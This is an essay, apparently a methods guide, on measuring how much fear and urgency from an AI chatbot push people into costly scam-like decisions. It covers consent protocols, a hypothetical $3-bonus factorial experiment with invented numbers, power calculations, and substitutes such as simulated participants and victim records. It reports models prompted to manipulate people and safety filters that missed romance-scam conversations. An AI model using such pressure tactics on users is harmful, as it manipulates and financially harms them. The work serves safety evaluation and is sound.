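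Better evidence could settle part of this dispute. It would be harder to object to such studies on grounds of harm if thousands of people agreed that they might be pressured, received moderately frightening messages about money, and recovered within an hour. But if even mild messages left some people afraid to open emails from their bank, the risk could less easily be called minimal. The rest of the dispute is about whether consenting to unspecified pressure counts as consenting to a particular frightening message. It seems reasonable to accept general consent when the worst likely outcome is fifteen minutes of distress over a few dollars, but not for messages that threaten someone's real savings, health or family.

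An experimenter can check whether general consent is likely to be enough by describing the whole study, including the deception, to other people from the same pool. If 8 out of 100 say they would object to taking part without knowing these details, a study of 1,000 people would enrol about 80 who would object. The experimenter should then make the consent form more specific or the message milder.

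### A protocol for mild pressure

The steps below would suit an experiment in which a chatbot falsely warns participants that they are about to lose a $3 bonus in a study account. The numbers are starting points to discuss with a review board and don't come from any regulation.

1. Screen people before they take part. List reasons to decline, such as a history of panic attacks, a recent loss to fraud or a current money crisis, and let people leave without saying which one applies. Pay them for their time anyway, so that they have less reason to lie. Screening removes some of the people whom fraudsters harm most, so the experiment may understate the pressure effect in the wider population.

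2. Ask for consent to possible pressure. Participants should read that some messages may be false and may try to worry or rush them. They should also read that nothing in the study concerns their own bank account, health or family. Forewarning will probably weaken the effect, but the comparison stays fair if the calm group reads the same form.

3. Set a dose ceiling. For example, the chatbot could send at most three frightening messages within five minutes, and never name a real bank. Test the mildest version on 20 people and try a stronger one only if nobody rates their distress above 70 out of 100. A severe reaction that affects one person in ten would still fail to appear among 20 people about 12% of the time, so passing this test doesn't prove that a message is safe.

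4. Write the stopping rule in advance. Every page needs a button that lets people leave with full pay. The software should also end the session if someone's distress passes 70 or they write that they are about to call the police. The experimenter should pause the whole study after any serious reaction, or if more than 3 of the first 100 people pass the limit. Stopping people early affects the results. If 30 out of 100 people comply, 64 refuse and 6 stop before deciding, the experimenter should report that compliance would have been between 30% and 36% had everyone continued.

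5. Monitor the model's output live. The Zurich researchers could read each comment before posting it because nobody expects an instant reply on a forum, but a live chat moves too fast for that. A second model can check each reply before the participant sees it, with a member of staff ready to step in. If 500 people each receive 10 replies, 1% of the replies break the rules and the checker catches 90% of those, five forbidden replies still get through. It is safer to write the threats in advance and let the model improvise only the rest, although the experiment then can't show how frightening the model's own threats would be.

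6. Debrief people immediately. They should learn which claims were false, that their own money was never at risk and that they don't need to do anything. The experimenter should also explain why the message works on ordinary people, so that nobody leaves feeling stupid. After a quiz and a final distress rating, anyone who is still well above their starting level should have the chance to talk to a trained member of staff. People who close the window early should get the same explanation by message within minutes.

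7. Follow up the next day and two weeks later. Ask whether people are still upset, whether they did anything because of the message and whether they now ignore genuine warnings from their bank. Someone who has learned to ignore real fraud alerts is worse off than before the study. The experimenter should try more than once to reach people who don't reply, because the most upset participants may be the ones avoiding the study.

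8. Compensate everyone fairly. Participants should receive full pay and the whole bonus whatever they decided, and the study should cover any costs it caused, such as counselling. The pay should not be so high that people put up with distress they would otherwise refuse. Participants can't know beforehand that the bonus is safe, since they would then have nothing to lose, so the debriefing has to disclose that deception too.

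## Building the comparison and calculating the result

A $3 bonus is enough for a complete evaluation that stays within the protections described above. The experiment below is hypothetical and its results are invented, but the calculations would work the same way with real results.

### The experiment

Each participant looks after eight study accounts in turn, each holding $3. A chatbot tells them that the account is about to be charged $1 and recommends moving the money to a second account. The warning is true for four of the accounts, where moving the money saves $1, and false for the other four, where the second account has a $1 charge. Participants can tell which is the case by opening a log of both accounts and reading it carefully. At the end, the software picks one account at random, and the participant receives its balance as a bonus.

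These offers suit the purpose better than investments because nobody can reasonably prefer to lose the dollar, whereas cautious and bold people can reasonably disagree about a risky fund.

The calm message reads: "Here is an update on your account. A $1 charge is about to reach it. I recommend moving the money to the second account now, using the button below." The pressuring message reads: "Your money is in danger! A $1 charge is about to hit it. I recommend moving the money to the second account now, before it's too late!" Both make the same claim and recommendation at about the same length. The second combines fear with urgency, so the experiment can measure their joint effect but not the effect of each.

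Half of the participants have no time limit. The others see a neutral countdown set to the median time people took in a pilot study, and if it runs out, the money stays where it is. The experimenter assigns the message and the time limit at random, which gives four groups, or cells. A fifth group has no chatbot and no time limit, and reads the calm text as an ordinary notice on the page.

| Share of bad offers accepted (invented) | No time limit | Time limit |
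|---|---|---|
| Calm chatbot | 20% | 24% |
| Pressuring chatbot | 26% | 38% |

The pressure effect is 26 − 20 = 6 percentage points without a time limit and 38 − 24 = 14 points with one. The interaction between pressure and the time limit is the difference between these effects, 14 − 6 = 8 points.

If people who read the notice accept 15% of bad offers, the calm chatbot adds 5 points. An experimenter who compared only the notice with the pressuring chatbot would report an effect of 11 points, nearly half of which would not come from pressure.

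The number to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A chatbot can seldom impose a real time limit, so the 6 points are the best guide to what it could achieve by talking. The 14 points apply where something else, such as an auction, imposes the limit. A payment company can use the interaction to estimate how much it could weaken pressure by removing a countdown from its own page.

The average of 6 and 14 points is 10, which describes neither situation. In *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (2025), Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues ask researchers who test two treatments in a factorial trial to specify whether they want to estimate the effect of one treatment with or without the other. They searched for published trials that did this well and found none, so they adapted two as examples.

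The experimenter writes all of these messages in advance. To evaluate a particular model, they would instead have the model write both versions and ask independent readers to check that the facts match.

### How many people the experiment needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and count a result as significant if there is less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce one at least as large. For two groups, *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* sets out a standard approximation based on the bell curve. The same approach extends to four cells because the interaction is a difference of differences, as *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* shows.

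Each cell adds some uncertainty, equal to p(1 − p) divided by the number of people in it, where p is the share who accept. The four values of p(1 − p) add up to:

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.76 + 0.26 × 0.74 + 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.7704

The number of people needed per cell is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.7704 / 0.08² = 7.84 × 0.7704 / 0.0064 ≈ 944

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 0.08 from the 8-point interaction. Four cells of 944 people make 3,776, and a control group of another 944 brings the total to 4,720. This control group is large enough to detect the chatbot's own 5-point effect, which requires about 902 people per group.

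Simpler questions need far fewer people:

| Effect to detect | People per group | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure effect with a time limit (14 points) | 168 | 2 | 336 |
| Average pressure effect (10 points) | 151 | 4 | 604 |
| Pressure effect without a time limit (6 points) | 768 | 2 | 1,536 |
| Difference between the two pressure effects (8 points) | 944 | 4 | 3,776 |

An evaluator who mainly wants to know what a chatbot can do by talking could therefore drop the countdown and recruit 1,536 people. Kahan and colleagues note that many trials designed to study an interaction are too small to detect one.

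Estimating the interaction takes more people than estimating the average effect because the interaction combines the random error of all four cells. Its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is twice that of the average effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, a 2023 post, also assumes that the interaction is only half as large as the average effect, which multiplies the sample by four again. Here the interaction is 8 points and the average effect is 10, so estimating the interaction takes 4 × (10/8)² = 6.25 times as many people.

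The number of people needed per cell also depends on whether removing the time limit would eliminate the pressure effect or only shrink it. According to a calculation on the research methods blog Data Colada, if a second condition reduces an effect by 70%, a study of the difference needs four times as many people per cell as a study of the original effect. In this example, removing the time limit reduces the pressure effect by 57%, from 14 points to 6, and the number needed per cell rises from 168 to 944.

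Schweizer and Köppel (2025), in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, cite an analysis of large replication projects in which 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. They think low power is a likely reason. If 20 of every 100 interactions that researchers test are real, studies with 80% power will detect 16 of them and produce about 4 false positives, so 80% of their significant results will be right. With 150 people per cell, the experiment described here would have only about 20% power. Studies with that much power would detect 4 of the 20 real interactions and still produce about 4 false positives, so half of their significant results would be wrong.

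Even 944 people per cell give a fairly rough estimate. An estimate of 8 points would have a 95% interval from about 2 to 14. If the true interaction were only 4 points, the experiment would fail to detect it about 70% of the time.

The calculation assumes that each person decides on one bad offer. Four decisions from one person contain less information than one decision each from four people, because a trusting person tends to accept all of them. If k is the number of bad offers per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions, the number of people needed changes by a factor of:

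[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

With four bad offers per person and a correlation of 0.3 between each person's decisions, the required sample falls to 0.475 of the original 944 people per cell, or about 448. Eight bad offers would still require 366, so adding more offers soon helps little. The correlation is unknown before the pilot study, and some people will drop out, so recruiting the full 944 per cell is safer if the budget allows. Analyzing four decisions from each of 944 people as if they came from 3,776 separate people would make the result look much more certain than it is.

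### Telling worse judgement from readiness to say yes

The results for bad offers can't show whether participants judged the offers worse or became readier to accept anything. Adding the good offers makes it possible to calculate discrimination (d′) and response bias (c):

| Cell (invented results) | Good offers accepted | Bad offers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, no time limit | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
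| Calm, time limit | 66% | 24% | 1.12 | 0.15 |
| Pressuring, no time limit | 75% | 26% | 1.32 | −0.02 |
| Pressuring, time limit | 74% | 38% | 0.95 | −0.17 |

Between the first cell and the last, d′ falls from 1.37 to 0.95 and c from 0.16 to −0.17. Participants became worse at telling good offers from bad, and they went from leaning slightly towards no to leaning slightly towards yes. If only their response bias had changed, they would have accepted about 80% of good offers and 30% of bad ones, but they accepted fewer good offers and more bad ones than that.

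The middle rows help explain why. The time limit alone lowered discrimination and hardly affected response bias, while pressure alone shifted response bias and hardly affected discrimination. A general scam warning that restored the original level of caution would therefore work well against pressure alone, bringing acceptance back to about 69% of good offers and 21% of bad ones. With both pressure and a time limit, people with the same caution would accept 62% of good offers and 26% of bad ones, so they would need more time as well as a warning.

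These d′ scores come from the acceptance rates of whole groups, because four good and four bad offers per person are too few to score people individually. A statistical model that estimates everyone's discrimination and bias together avoids this problem.

Converting the rates to the bell-curve scale also helps with interactions that can appear just because of how people's inclinations turn into answers. A small push changes more decisions when many people are undecided than when almost everyone is sure to refuse. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* warns that an interaction smaller than both main effects may only reflect this, and the interaction in this example is that small.

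On the bell-curve scale, pressure increased acceptance by 0.20 without a time limit and by 0.40 with one. If the increase had been 0.20 in both cases, acceptance under the time limit would have risen from 24% to about 31%, not 38%. The choice of scale therefore accounts for less than one of the eight percentage points. Another scale might remove the interaction, but it would not change how many people lost a dollar.

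### Checking that participants felt the pressure

A treatment check can ask people how they feel or measure how their bodies respond. Each method has its own costs and distortions:

| Check | What it can show | Cost | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short anxiety scale, with about six questions | General tension | Under a minute | Can miss the difference between fear and other kinds of upset |
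| Mood scale, with separate words for fear and anger | Which emotion people noticed | A minute or two | A long list interrupts the task |
| Felt time pressure | Whether the countdown rushed people | Under a minute | People who ask for it afterwards rely on participants' memory |
| Heart rate | Arousal | A sensor for every participant | Movement, caffeine and fitness |
| Skin conductance, or how much the skin sweats | Arousal from moment to moment | Electrodes, usually in a laboratory | Typing and room temperature |
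| Cortisol | The slow stress response | Several saliva samples and laboratory tests | Peaks long after a quick decision and varies with the time of day |

Bodily measures can reveal arousal that people don't notice, but they are poor at identifying fear. Siegel (2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies of emotion and found that patterns of bodily response did not clearly distinguish between emotions. *How to improve eyewitness testimony research* cites an earlier review with a more favorable conclusion, but only about combinations of several measures. Either way, a faster heartbeat alone can't show whether a participant is frightened, angry or enjoying the game. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* recommends physiological measures for subtle changes in arousal and self-reports for what people feel.

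The questions need to name the emotion. In *An Experimental Examination of the Interaction between Mood Induction Task and Personality*, two laboratory tasks left people 0.45 standard deviations more upset but not significantly more afraid. An evaluator who had asked only about negative feelings could have concluded that the tasks were frightening. *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear* used a better check, mixing words for fear and anger with words for other emotions and motives. Mixing the words also makes it harder for participants to guess what the experimenter hopes to find.

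Asking about an emotion may also change it. In *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, Kassam and Mendes (2013) had people do difficult mental arithmetic. An evaluator criticised some of them in an annoyed tone, to make them angry, and others in a warm tone, to make them ashamed. A third group worked alone without criticism. Half of the participants answered questions about their feelings before and after the arithmetic, and the other half answered questions about their use of technology.

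During the next task, heart rate averaged 11.2 beats per minute above resting level in people who had not described their feelings and 7.9 in those who had. Describing their feelings also reduced the rise in the amount of blood the heart pumped among angry participants, but not among ashamed ones.

Kassam and Mendes did not test fear, and the earlier studies they cite had conflicting results. In one experiment, making people more aware of their fear left them more reluctant to approach a snake. In other studies, putting a feeling into words reduced distress and fear. Kassam and Mendes's groups were also small, with 15 to 19 people each. Participants answered 24 questions each time, so one or two questions may well have less effect.

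The safest solution is to ask a random third of participants about their feelings just before their first decision, and the rest only after their last. In this experiment, comparing the two groups would detect an overall change in acceptance of about 4 points or more. If the questions changed decisions, the experimenter could take the main result from the participants asked only at the end.

### How much fear to expect

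Experimenters can reliably change people's emotions when that is their only aim. In *The manipulation of affect* (2020), Joseph, Chan and colleagues pooled 874 samples with 53,509 participants and found an average change of 1.32 standard deviations. The size of the change depended on the method, the emotion and the participants' gender. *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* found similar average effects for film clips, between 1.22 and 1.77.

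Researchers can also change people's moods online. In *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures* (2019), Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues made people sadder by 1.28 standard deviations with four minutes of video and four minutes of music. But the instructions also told participants to get into the mood, so some may have reported the sadness they thought the researchers wanted.

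The frightening health messages that Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed raised fear by one standard deviation, but they concerned illness and death. A three-sentence warning about a dollar will almost certainly raise fear less, so planning for about 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations seems more realistic. Inducing time pressure with a countdown is easier than inducing fear. In *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, the time limit raised felt time pressure by 0.84 standard deviations.

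If the message's effect on decisions depends on fear, a message that arouses little fear can make the experiment too expensive to run. Halving the difference in fear might halve the pressure effect from 6 points to 3, and detecting a 3-point effect takes roughly four times as many people.

A significant treatment check is also not enough. With 944 people per cell, a difference in fear of just 0.13 standard deviations would probably be significant, although hardly anyone would notice such a small change. The experimenter should set a minimum difference in advance, such as 0.4 standard deviations, and run a pilot to confirm that the message reaches it. A pilot with 100 people per group has about 80% power to detect a difference of 0.4. If the strongest message that the ethics board allows falls short of the minimum, it is better to stop there than to recruit thousands of people for a test that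 applies too little pressure.

### Measuring what people do and whether they regret it

The main outcome here is an action that costs a dollar. Asking for larger commitments in steps would show how much people are willing to commit. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants who agreed to sign a petition whether they would also write a statement of support, and let donors give up their bonus in steps of 10%. But in the finance experiments, they told participants that they couldn't change their investment plan after the conversation.

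An evaluator should also record whether people check the chatbot's message before deciding. In this experiment, they can open the log or ask a staff member who knows nothing about the message. Suppose that, without a time limit, 60% of people who get the calm message open the log before deciding, compared with 45% of those who get the pressuring message. The pressure would then have reduced the share who open the log by 15 percentage points, even though everyone had time to do so.

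That still doesn't prove that skipping the check caused the extra losses. To test this, the experimenter could open the log automatically for a random half of participants. If the pressure effect fell from 6 points to 1 when the log opened automatically, skipped checks would explain most of it. Detecting that 5-point difference would take about 1,900 people per cell, so this test probably belongs in a follow-up experiment.

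A cooling-off period shows how many decisions people stand by once the fear or urgency has passed. Because participants need a prompt debriefing, the wait has to fit into the same session. They could spend half an hour on a dull task, since most people in Heyers and colleagues' experiment had largely recovered from a much stronger stressor in that time. Participants would then see each decision again, with the log one click away, and either confirm or reverse it. Requiring a choice matters because people often do nothing when they have that option, even if they have changed their minds.

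| Bad offers, no time limit (invented results) | Accepted at first | Still accepted after half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Calm chatbot | 20% | 16% |
| Pressuring chatbot | 26% | 17% |
| Pressure effect | 6 points | 1 point |

With these results, a bank that held large payments for half an hour could prevent most of the harm that pressure adds. The original 6 points would still apply to irreversible payments. The experimenter should also check that people mostly kept the good offers. Participants shouldn't learn about the second chance beforehand, because a decision has low stakes when people know they can undo it.

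Regret is a separate outcome, because someone may regret a decision and still not bother to reverse it. A useful question to ask before the debriefing is whether participants would make the same choice again. Once they learn which offers were bad, anyone who lost a dollar is likely to regret their choice, whether or not the chatbot pressured them.

The experimenter should compare regret across all bad offers, not only the accepted ones, because pressure changes who accepts. Suppose that 30% of people who accept a bad offer from the calm chatbot regret it, compared with 50% for the pressuring chatbot. Multiplying these figures by the acceptance rates gives the share of bad offers that people accept and regret, which is 20% × 30% = 6% with the calm chatbot and 26% × 50% = 13% with the pressuring one.

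### Errors in the analysis

Felt fear can correlate with compliance without causing it, although researchers often treat the correlation as proof that it does. For example, 40 of 100 people might believe the chatbot's warning and 60 might doubt it. Half of the believers and a tenth of the doubters would accept a bad offer, whether or not they are afraid. Believers are more likely to be afraid, so 30 of them might be, along with 6 of the doubters. About 43% of the frightened people would then accept the offer, compared with 16% of the others, even though fear had no effect.

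Adjusting for how much people believed the warning may help, but those who felt more fear may also differ in other ways. Stronger evidence would come from randomly assigning people to several wordings that make the same claim but cause different amounts of fear. If acceptance rose steadily with the fear each wording caused, fear would be a more convincing explanation. Even then, the wordings might differ in something else, such as how sincere the chatbot sounded.

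If pressure makes people decide faster, fewer of them will run out of time, and dropping those who do can distort the pressure effect. Suppose that, of every 100 people with a countdown, 10 in the calm group and 2 in the pressuring group are still checking when it ends. Dropping them raises acceptance from 24% to 27% in the calm group and from 38% to 39% in the pressuring group. The pressure effect falls from 14 points to 12, and the interaction from 8 to 6. Counting every unfinished decision as a refusal avoids this distortion. In *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, Lyu and colleagues did not explain how they scored people who failed to answer in time.

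People who leave the study are harder to handle because nobody knows what they would have decided. The experimenter should at least report how many people started and finished in each group. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues did this for all seven of their groups. The final samples contained between 81% and 89% of the people who had started, with no significant difference between the groups.

Messages can also differ in the information they contain. If the pressuring message added "and you won't get it back", participants would learn that the charge was permanent, which is a good reason to act. Before the experiment, independent readers should list every claim in each message, and the experimenter should remove any claim that appears in only one. Testing participants' memory afterwards is less reliable, since pressure might make them forget what they read.

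A last error is to compare two significance tests instead of testing the difference between the effects. With 300 people per cell and the acceptance rates above, the pressure effect would be significant with a time limit (p < 0.001) but not without one (p = 0.08). A direct test of the 8-point difference between these effects gives p = 0.11, so the experiment hasn't shown that the time limit matters. Data Colada suggests that this error is one reason so many small studies appear to have found interactions. A developer who concluded that pressure works only when time is short might ignore a chatbot that pressures people without a countdown. Yet the best estimate is that this pressure leads people to accept 6 more of every 100 bad offers, losing a dollar on each.

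## Gathering evidence without exposing people to distress

A $3 bonus can't show what happens when a chatbot threatens someone's savings, and ethical limits rule out testing that directly. Evaluators can turn to four kinds of indirect evidence:

| Evidence | What it measures | What it can't show | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated participants | How often a model uses manipulative tactics | How many people would comply | Compare with the same model's replies to real people |
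| Observers | Whether people recognise a scam or find it convincing | What they would do as its target | Ask observers to predict the result of a real experiment |
| Consented simulations | How people respond to pressure they expect | How they would respond to a surprise | Vary how much warning participants get |
| Victims' accounts and scam records | What fraudsters do and what victims remember | Whether the pressure caused the loss | Include people who got the same messages and didn't pay |

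### Simulated participants

When a language model plays the person being influenced, evaluators can run thousands of conversations and allow threats that no review board would accept in a study with people. Akbulut and colleagues generated such conversations about public policy, alongside their experiments with people. They gave each simulated participant one of four characters, combining high or low expertise with high or low resistance to the model's suggestions.

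| Instruction to the model | Replies with manipulative cues, simulated participants | Replies with manipulative cues, real people |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate the participant | 64.5% | 30.3% |
| Pursue a goal, with no instruction to manipulate | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| Help the participant decide | 1.9% | Not tested |

The simulated rates are 2.1 and 2.5 times the real ones. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. For example, they may resist more. Suppose a model uses manipulative cues in 10% of its replies to agreeable people and 40% of its replies to resistant ones. If one real person in ten is resistant, the overall rate is 13%. If half of the simulated participants are resistant, the overall rate is 25%, even though the model treats each type of person the same way in both cases.

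Simulated and real conversations may also use different prompts. Akbulut and colleagues note that they could prompt the model to act more adversarially when no real person would see its replies. An evaluator who wants to compare the two should use the same prompt for both.

The simulations did reproduce the overall pattern. With both real and simulated participants, the instruction to manipulate roughly tripled the rate, and the same three cues were the most common. Suppose an evaluator had known the real rate only for the model instructed to manipulate, and had assumed that simulations always exaggerate by the same factor. They would have predicted a real rate of 10.5% without the instruction, close to the actual 8.8%. A developer could therefore estimate the exaggeration from a small number of real conversations and use simulations for the rest. But this evidence comes from one model discussing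 one subject, so the developer should repeat the comparison for each new model.

The 1.9% rate also suggests that the judge, though unreliable on borderline cases, rarely flags replies from a model whose only goal is to help.

Automated checks can also miss manipulation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al.) reports that popular safety filters detected none of the romance-scam conversations tested. A result of no detections therefore means little until the evaluator has shown that the filter catches known examples.

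*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) describes a test of whether models will run a marketplace scam in which the buyer pays in advance. The seller's prompt plainly describes the scam, and no people take part. This kind of test can show whether a model refuses openly fraudulent work, but not whether buyers would pay or whether the model would refuse if its operator disguised the purpose.

Simulated participants are much less reliable for measuring efficacy than for measuring how the model under test behaves. The model writes its own replies either way, so a simulated participant only has to be realistic enough to draw out its usual behaviour. But efficacy depends on how a person reacts, and in a simulation a second language model produces that reaction. This second model has no money at risk, and a deadline doesn't make it skip parts of the message.

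*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared such reactions with real ones, using older posts from r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum in the Zurich experiment, where users publicly mark replies that changed their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not, and asked eight models to play the poster and judge each reply. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, but its agreement with people was only 0.178 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

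Purely emotional replies succeeded with people 41.67% of the time and with the models 24.34% of the time on average, so an evaluator who relied on these models could underestimate emotional tactics. The size of the gap is uncertain because only about 60 of the 6,032 replies were purely emotional, which gives the human figure a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 54%. Half of the replies in the sample were successful by design, so the human figure means that purely emotional replies did somewhat worse than average, not that emotional appeals persuade 42% of people. The category also included appeals to empathy and shared identity, and the researchers did not report results for fear separately.

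The wording of the prompt made an even larger difference. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight judged fewer replies persuasive. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged about 80% of replies persuasive when it played the poster and about 20% when it was an observer. The correct figure was 50%. An evaluator could therefore make the same messages look far more or less persuasive by changing the prompt.

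The models' answers also matched each other considerably more than they matched people's, so getting the same answer from several models is weak confirmation. A better check is whether a simulation can predict human results that the models haven't seen, including the difference between calm and frightening messages. If 20% of people complied with the calm message and 26% with the frightening one, a simulation that predicted 23% for both would match the average but miss the six-point difference caused by pressure.

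### People who judge scams aimed at someone else

In an observer study, participants read or listen to a scam without being its target. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, had 98 people follow a call from a fake prosecutor, using a script that drew on Korean police records. The researchers could not ethically stage a real scam, so they told participants that the caller might be a prosecutor or a fraudster. One group listened without help, another got a single warning, and a third got predictions of what the caller would say next at each stage.

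Among people who listened without help, the average suspicion rating was 5.07 at the start. It fell to 4.13 as the caller set up a recorded investigation, then rose to 5.23 when the caller asked for financial information. People who saw the predictions averaged 6.27 at that point, though the evidence for a difference between the groups is modest (p = 0.039, with five stages tested).

This is useful for deciding when to warn people, but it provides little evidence about fear. Participants' anxiety did not change significantly from stage to stage, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that high initial suspicion limited what they could learn about anxiety. The scripted threats may not have frightened participants much.

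In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) came closer to the comparison a pressure evaluation needs. They recorded the same four scam scripts in calm and urgent voices, using both human and AI speakers, and played the 16 clips to 22 people. To avoid distressing anyone, they ended each clip before the caller made a request.

The listeners judged whether each voice was human or AI and were right 37.5% of the time. The researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so this doesn't show that people did worse than guessing. Urgency may have made the AI voices sound more human. "Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent AI clips but only two of the four calm ones, although with so few clips this could easily be chance.

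Testing whether a voice sounds human doesn't show whether people will do what it asks. A customer might obey an obviously automated alert from her bank but hang up on a human caller. An evaluator could keep the calm and urgent versions, add a request to each, and ask listeners what they would do.

Observers' answers would probably understate the fake bank message's effect on a real target. Observers have no money at risk and have attention to spare for the message's flaws, which a frightened customer may overlook. A calm observer may also find it hard to imagine how differently they would think in the customer's place.

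Observers can also make the opposite mistake. Chen, Chen and Li cite research on the third-person effect, the tendency to believe that persuasive messages influence others more than oneself. Suppose that 26% of people who receive a message comply. Observers might predict a rate of 10% for themselves and 45% for other people. An evaluator should ask for both predictions and compare them with the results of a mild experiment. Observers are more dependable when they don't have to imagine being frightened, for example when they check that two messages make the same claims.

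### Exercises in which people know pressure is coming

Fraud-awareness exercises put people in the target's position with their consent. *ImmuniFraug* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a chatbot plays a fraudster, using text, a voice and a picture of the supposed caller. It becomes more insistent over about five exchanges. Participants read a disclaimer first, can leave at any time by typing an exit word, and get an explanation of the fraudster's tactics at the end.

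The study compared the exercise with official reading material among 846 Chinese undergraduates. Students who did the exercise scored about 0.86 points higher on a fraud-awareness test, after adjustment for their backgrounds. The published group averages differ by only 0.33 points, which doesn't fit the reported significance test, so one of the averages may be a misprint. The test measured what students knew about fraud, so it doesn't show how many of them would have paid.

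In interviews with 15 participants in a simulated fraud, one said that the voice left little time to think, which suggests that an exercise can create some pressure even when people expect it. But knowing that the fraud was simulated changed how people behaved. Some looked harder for flaws in the fraudster's story, while others played along to see what would happen, including one who would have hung up in real life. Compliance in an exercise like this could therefore be lower or higher than in a real fraud.

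Curiosity can even look like a pressure effect. Suppose 10 out of 100 people play along with a calm fraudster, and 20 out of 100 play along with a dramatic one because the conversation is more entertaining. The experimenter would report a pressure effect of 10 percentage points although nobody felt pressured. People would be less inclined to play along if each bad decision cost them real money, as in the experiment with the $3 accounts. Asking them afterwards why they agreed would help identify those who still played along.

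As in other experiments, the exercise should mix genuine requests with frauds, so that participants can't succeed by refusing everything.

An experimenter can test how much forewarning matters by having all participants consent at the start to possible pressure, then reminding a random half just before the chatbot's message. If the pressure effect is 6 points without the reminder and 2 points with it, the effect might be larger than 6 in people who had no warning at all. If the reminder makes no difference, forewarning is less of a concern, though the consent form may already have put everyone on guard.

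### Victims' accounts and scam records

Real victims face full-strength pressure, with their own money at stake and usually no warning. But researchers don't decide who gets an urgent message, so it is hard to tell what effect the urgency had.

Anagha, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams*, surveyed people connected with a university in Hyderabad, 37 of whom had come across a suspicious job or internship offer in the past year. Of the 11 who reported urgency or time pressure, 4 paid, compared with none of the other 26. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005).

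Elsewhere, however, Anagha and colleagues count 16 payers among the same 37 people. The urgency comparison includes only four payers, possibly because only four victims of payment-based scams disclosed how much they had paid. If the other 12 payers all reported no urgency, 46% of people who reported no urgency would have paid, compared with 36% of those who reported it, reversing the association.

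The sample also has selection problems. The participants were young, highly educated and good with technology, and the people who suffered most may have avoided the survey. Memory could have strengthened the association, because someone who lost money may look for an explanation and remember a deadline that someone who ignored the offer has forgotten.

Fraudsters may also save urgent messages for people who are already close to paying. Suppose 100 people answer a fake job advertisement, 60 soon lose interest, and the fraudster tells the remaining 40 that the offer ends today. If 15 of them pay, every payment will have followed an urgent message, even if all 15 people would have paid without one.

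Interviews with fraud victims leave out people who didn't fall for the fraud. Even if all 71 victims whom Huang and colleagues interviewed had described threats, we wouldn't know how many other people got the same threats and hung up. In a separate survey, the same researchers compared 409 students who had been defrauded with 409 people who reported no fraud. Victims scored higher on gullibility and lower on truth-seeking. But they answered after the fraud, and the experience may have changed how they saw themselves.

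Recordings and transcripts don't depend on people's memories. Kim and colleagues drew on 571 Korean scam calls containing 48,229 utterances. An evaluator can use records like these to check whether a test's messages resemble those of real fraudsters. The records can't show how the same person would have responded to a calm caller, and the calls that reach the police may not be typical.

Banks could collect better evidence by asking every customer who reports a scam message to forward it, whether or not they paid. Comparing urgent messages with others would still not be a randomized experiment, but it would include people who refused to pay.

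A bank could also run an experiment that reduces pressure instead of adding it. It could hold a random half of large payments to new recipients for an hour and let customers cancel them. If customers cancelled many more fraudulent payments when there was a hold, the difference would show how much harm a delay prevents. It wouldn't show whether they cancelled because their fear had faded or because they had used the time to call someone.

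### Combining the evidence

The best starting point is an experiment that puts people under mild pressure within ethical limits. The evaluator can then check whether a cheaper or safer substitute, such as a simulation, would have predicted the results. The substitute's predictions should be recorded before the evaluator sees the human results, because it is easy to adjust a simulation until it matches a known answer.

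A few correct predictions are weak evidence that a substitute works. If it only has to predict which of two messages will get more compliance, random guessing would get five out of five right about 3% of the time. Predicting the size of the pressure effect is a harder test, and more useful to someone who has to decide whether a model is safe.

Agreement between substitutes is also less reassuring when they share a weakness. Observers, people in simulations they agreed to and people in mild experiments may all be on guard against a trick. If all three groups respond the same way, that is weak evidence of how people who suspect nothing would respond. Victims' accounts don't have this weakness, which makes them valuable despite their selection problems.

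A substitute that predicts the effects of mild pressure may be wrong about strong pressure. Suppose a pressuring message raises fear by 0.5 standard deviations and acceptance of bad offers by 6 percentage points, from 20% to 26%. If acceptance rose in proportion to fear, a fraud that raised fear by 2 standard deviations would add 24 points. But the effect could level off near 6 points, as Tannenbaum and colleagues' results for health messages suggest, or shrink if people became angry or suspicious. It could also exceed 24 points if very frightened people stopped checking offers altogether.

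Even the straight-line estimate is imprecise. With 768 people per group, the 95% interval for the 6-point effect runs from about 2 to 10 points. The straight-line estimate multiplies that effect by four, so its interval runs from about 7 to 41 points. Also testing a milder message would help show whether the effect grows in a straight line at low levels of fear. If that message had half the effect, detecting it would take about 2,900 people per group, and the result would still not show what happens at higher levels.

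Applying findings about a $1 loss to the loss of someone's life savings is a further extrapolation, because no experiment with small bonuses can show whether larger stakes would strengthen or weaken the effect.

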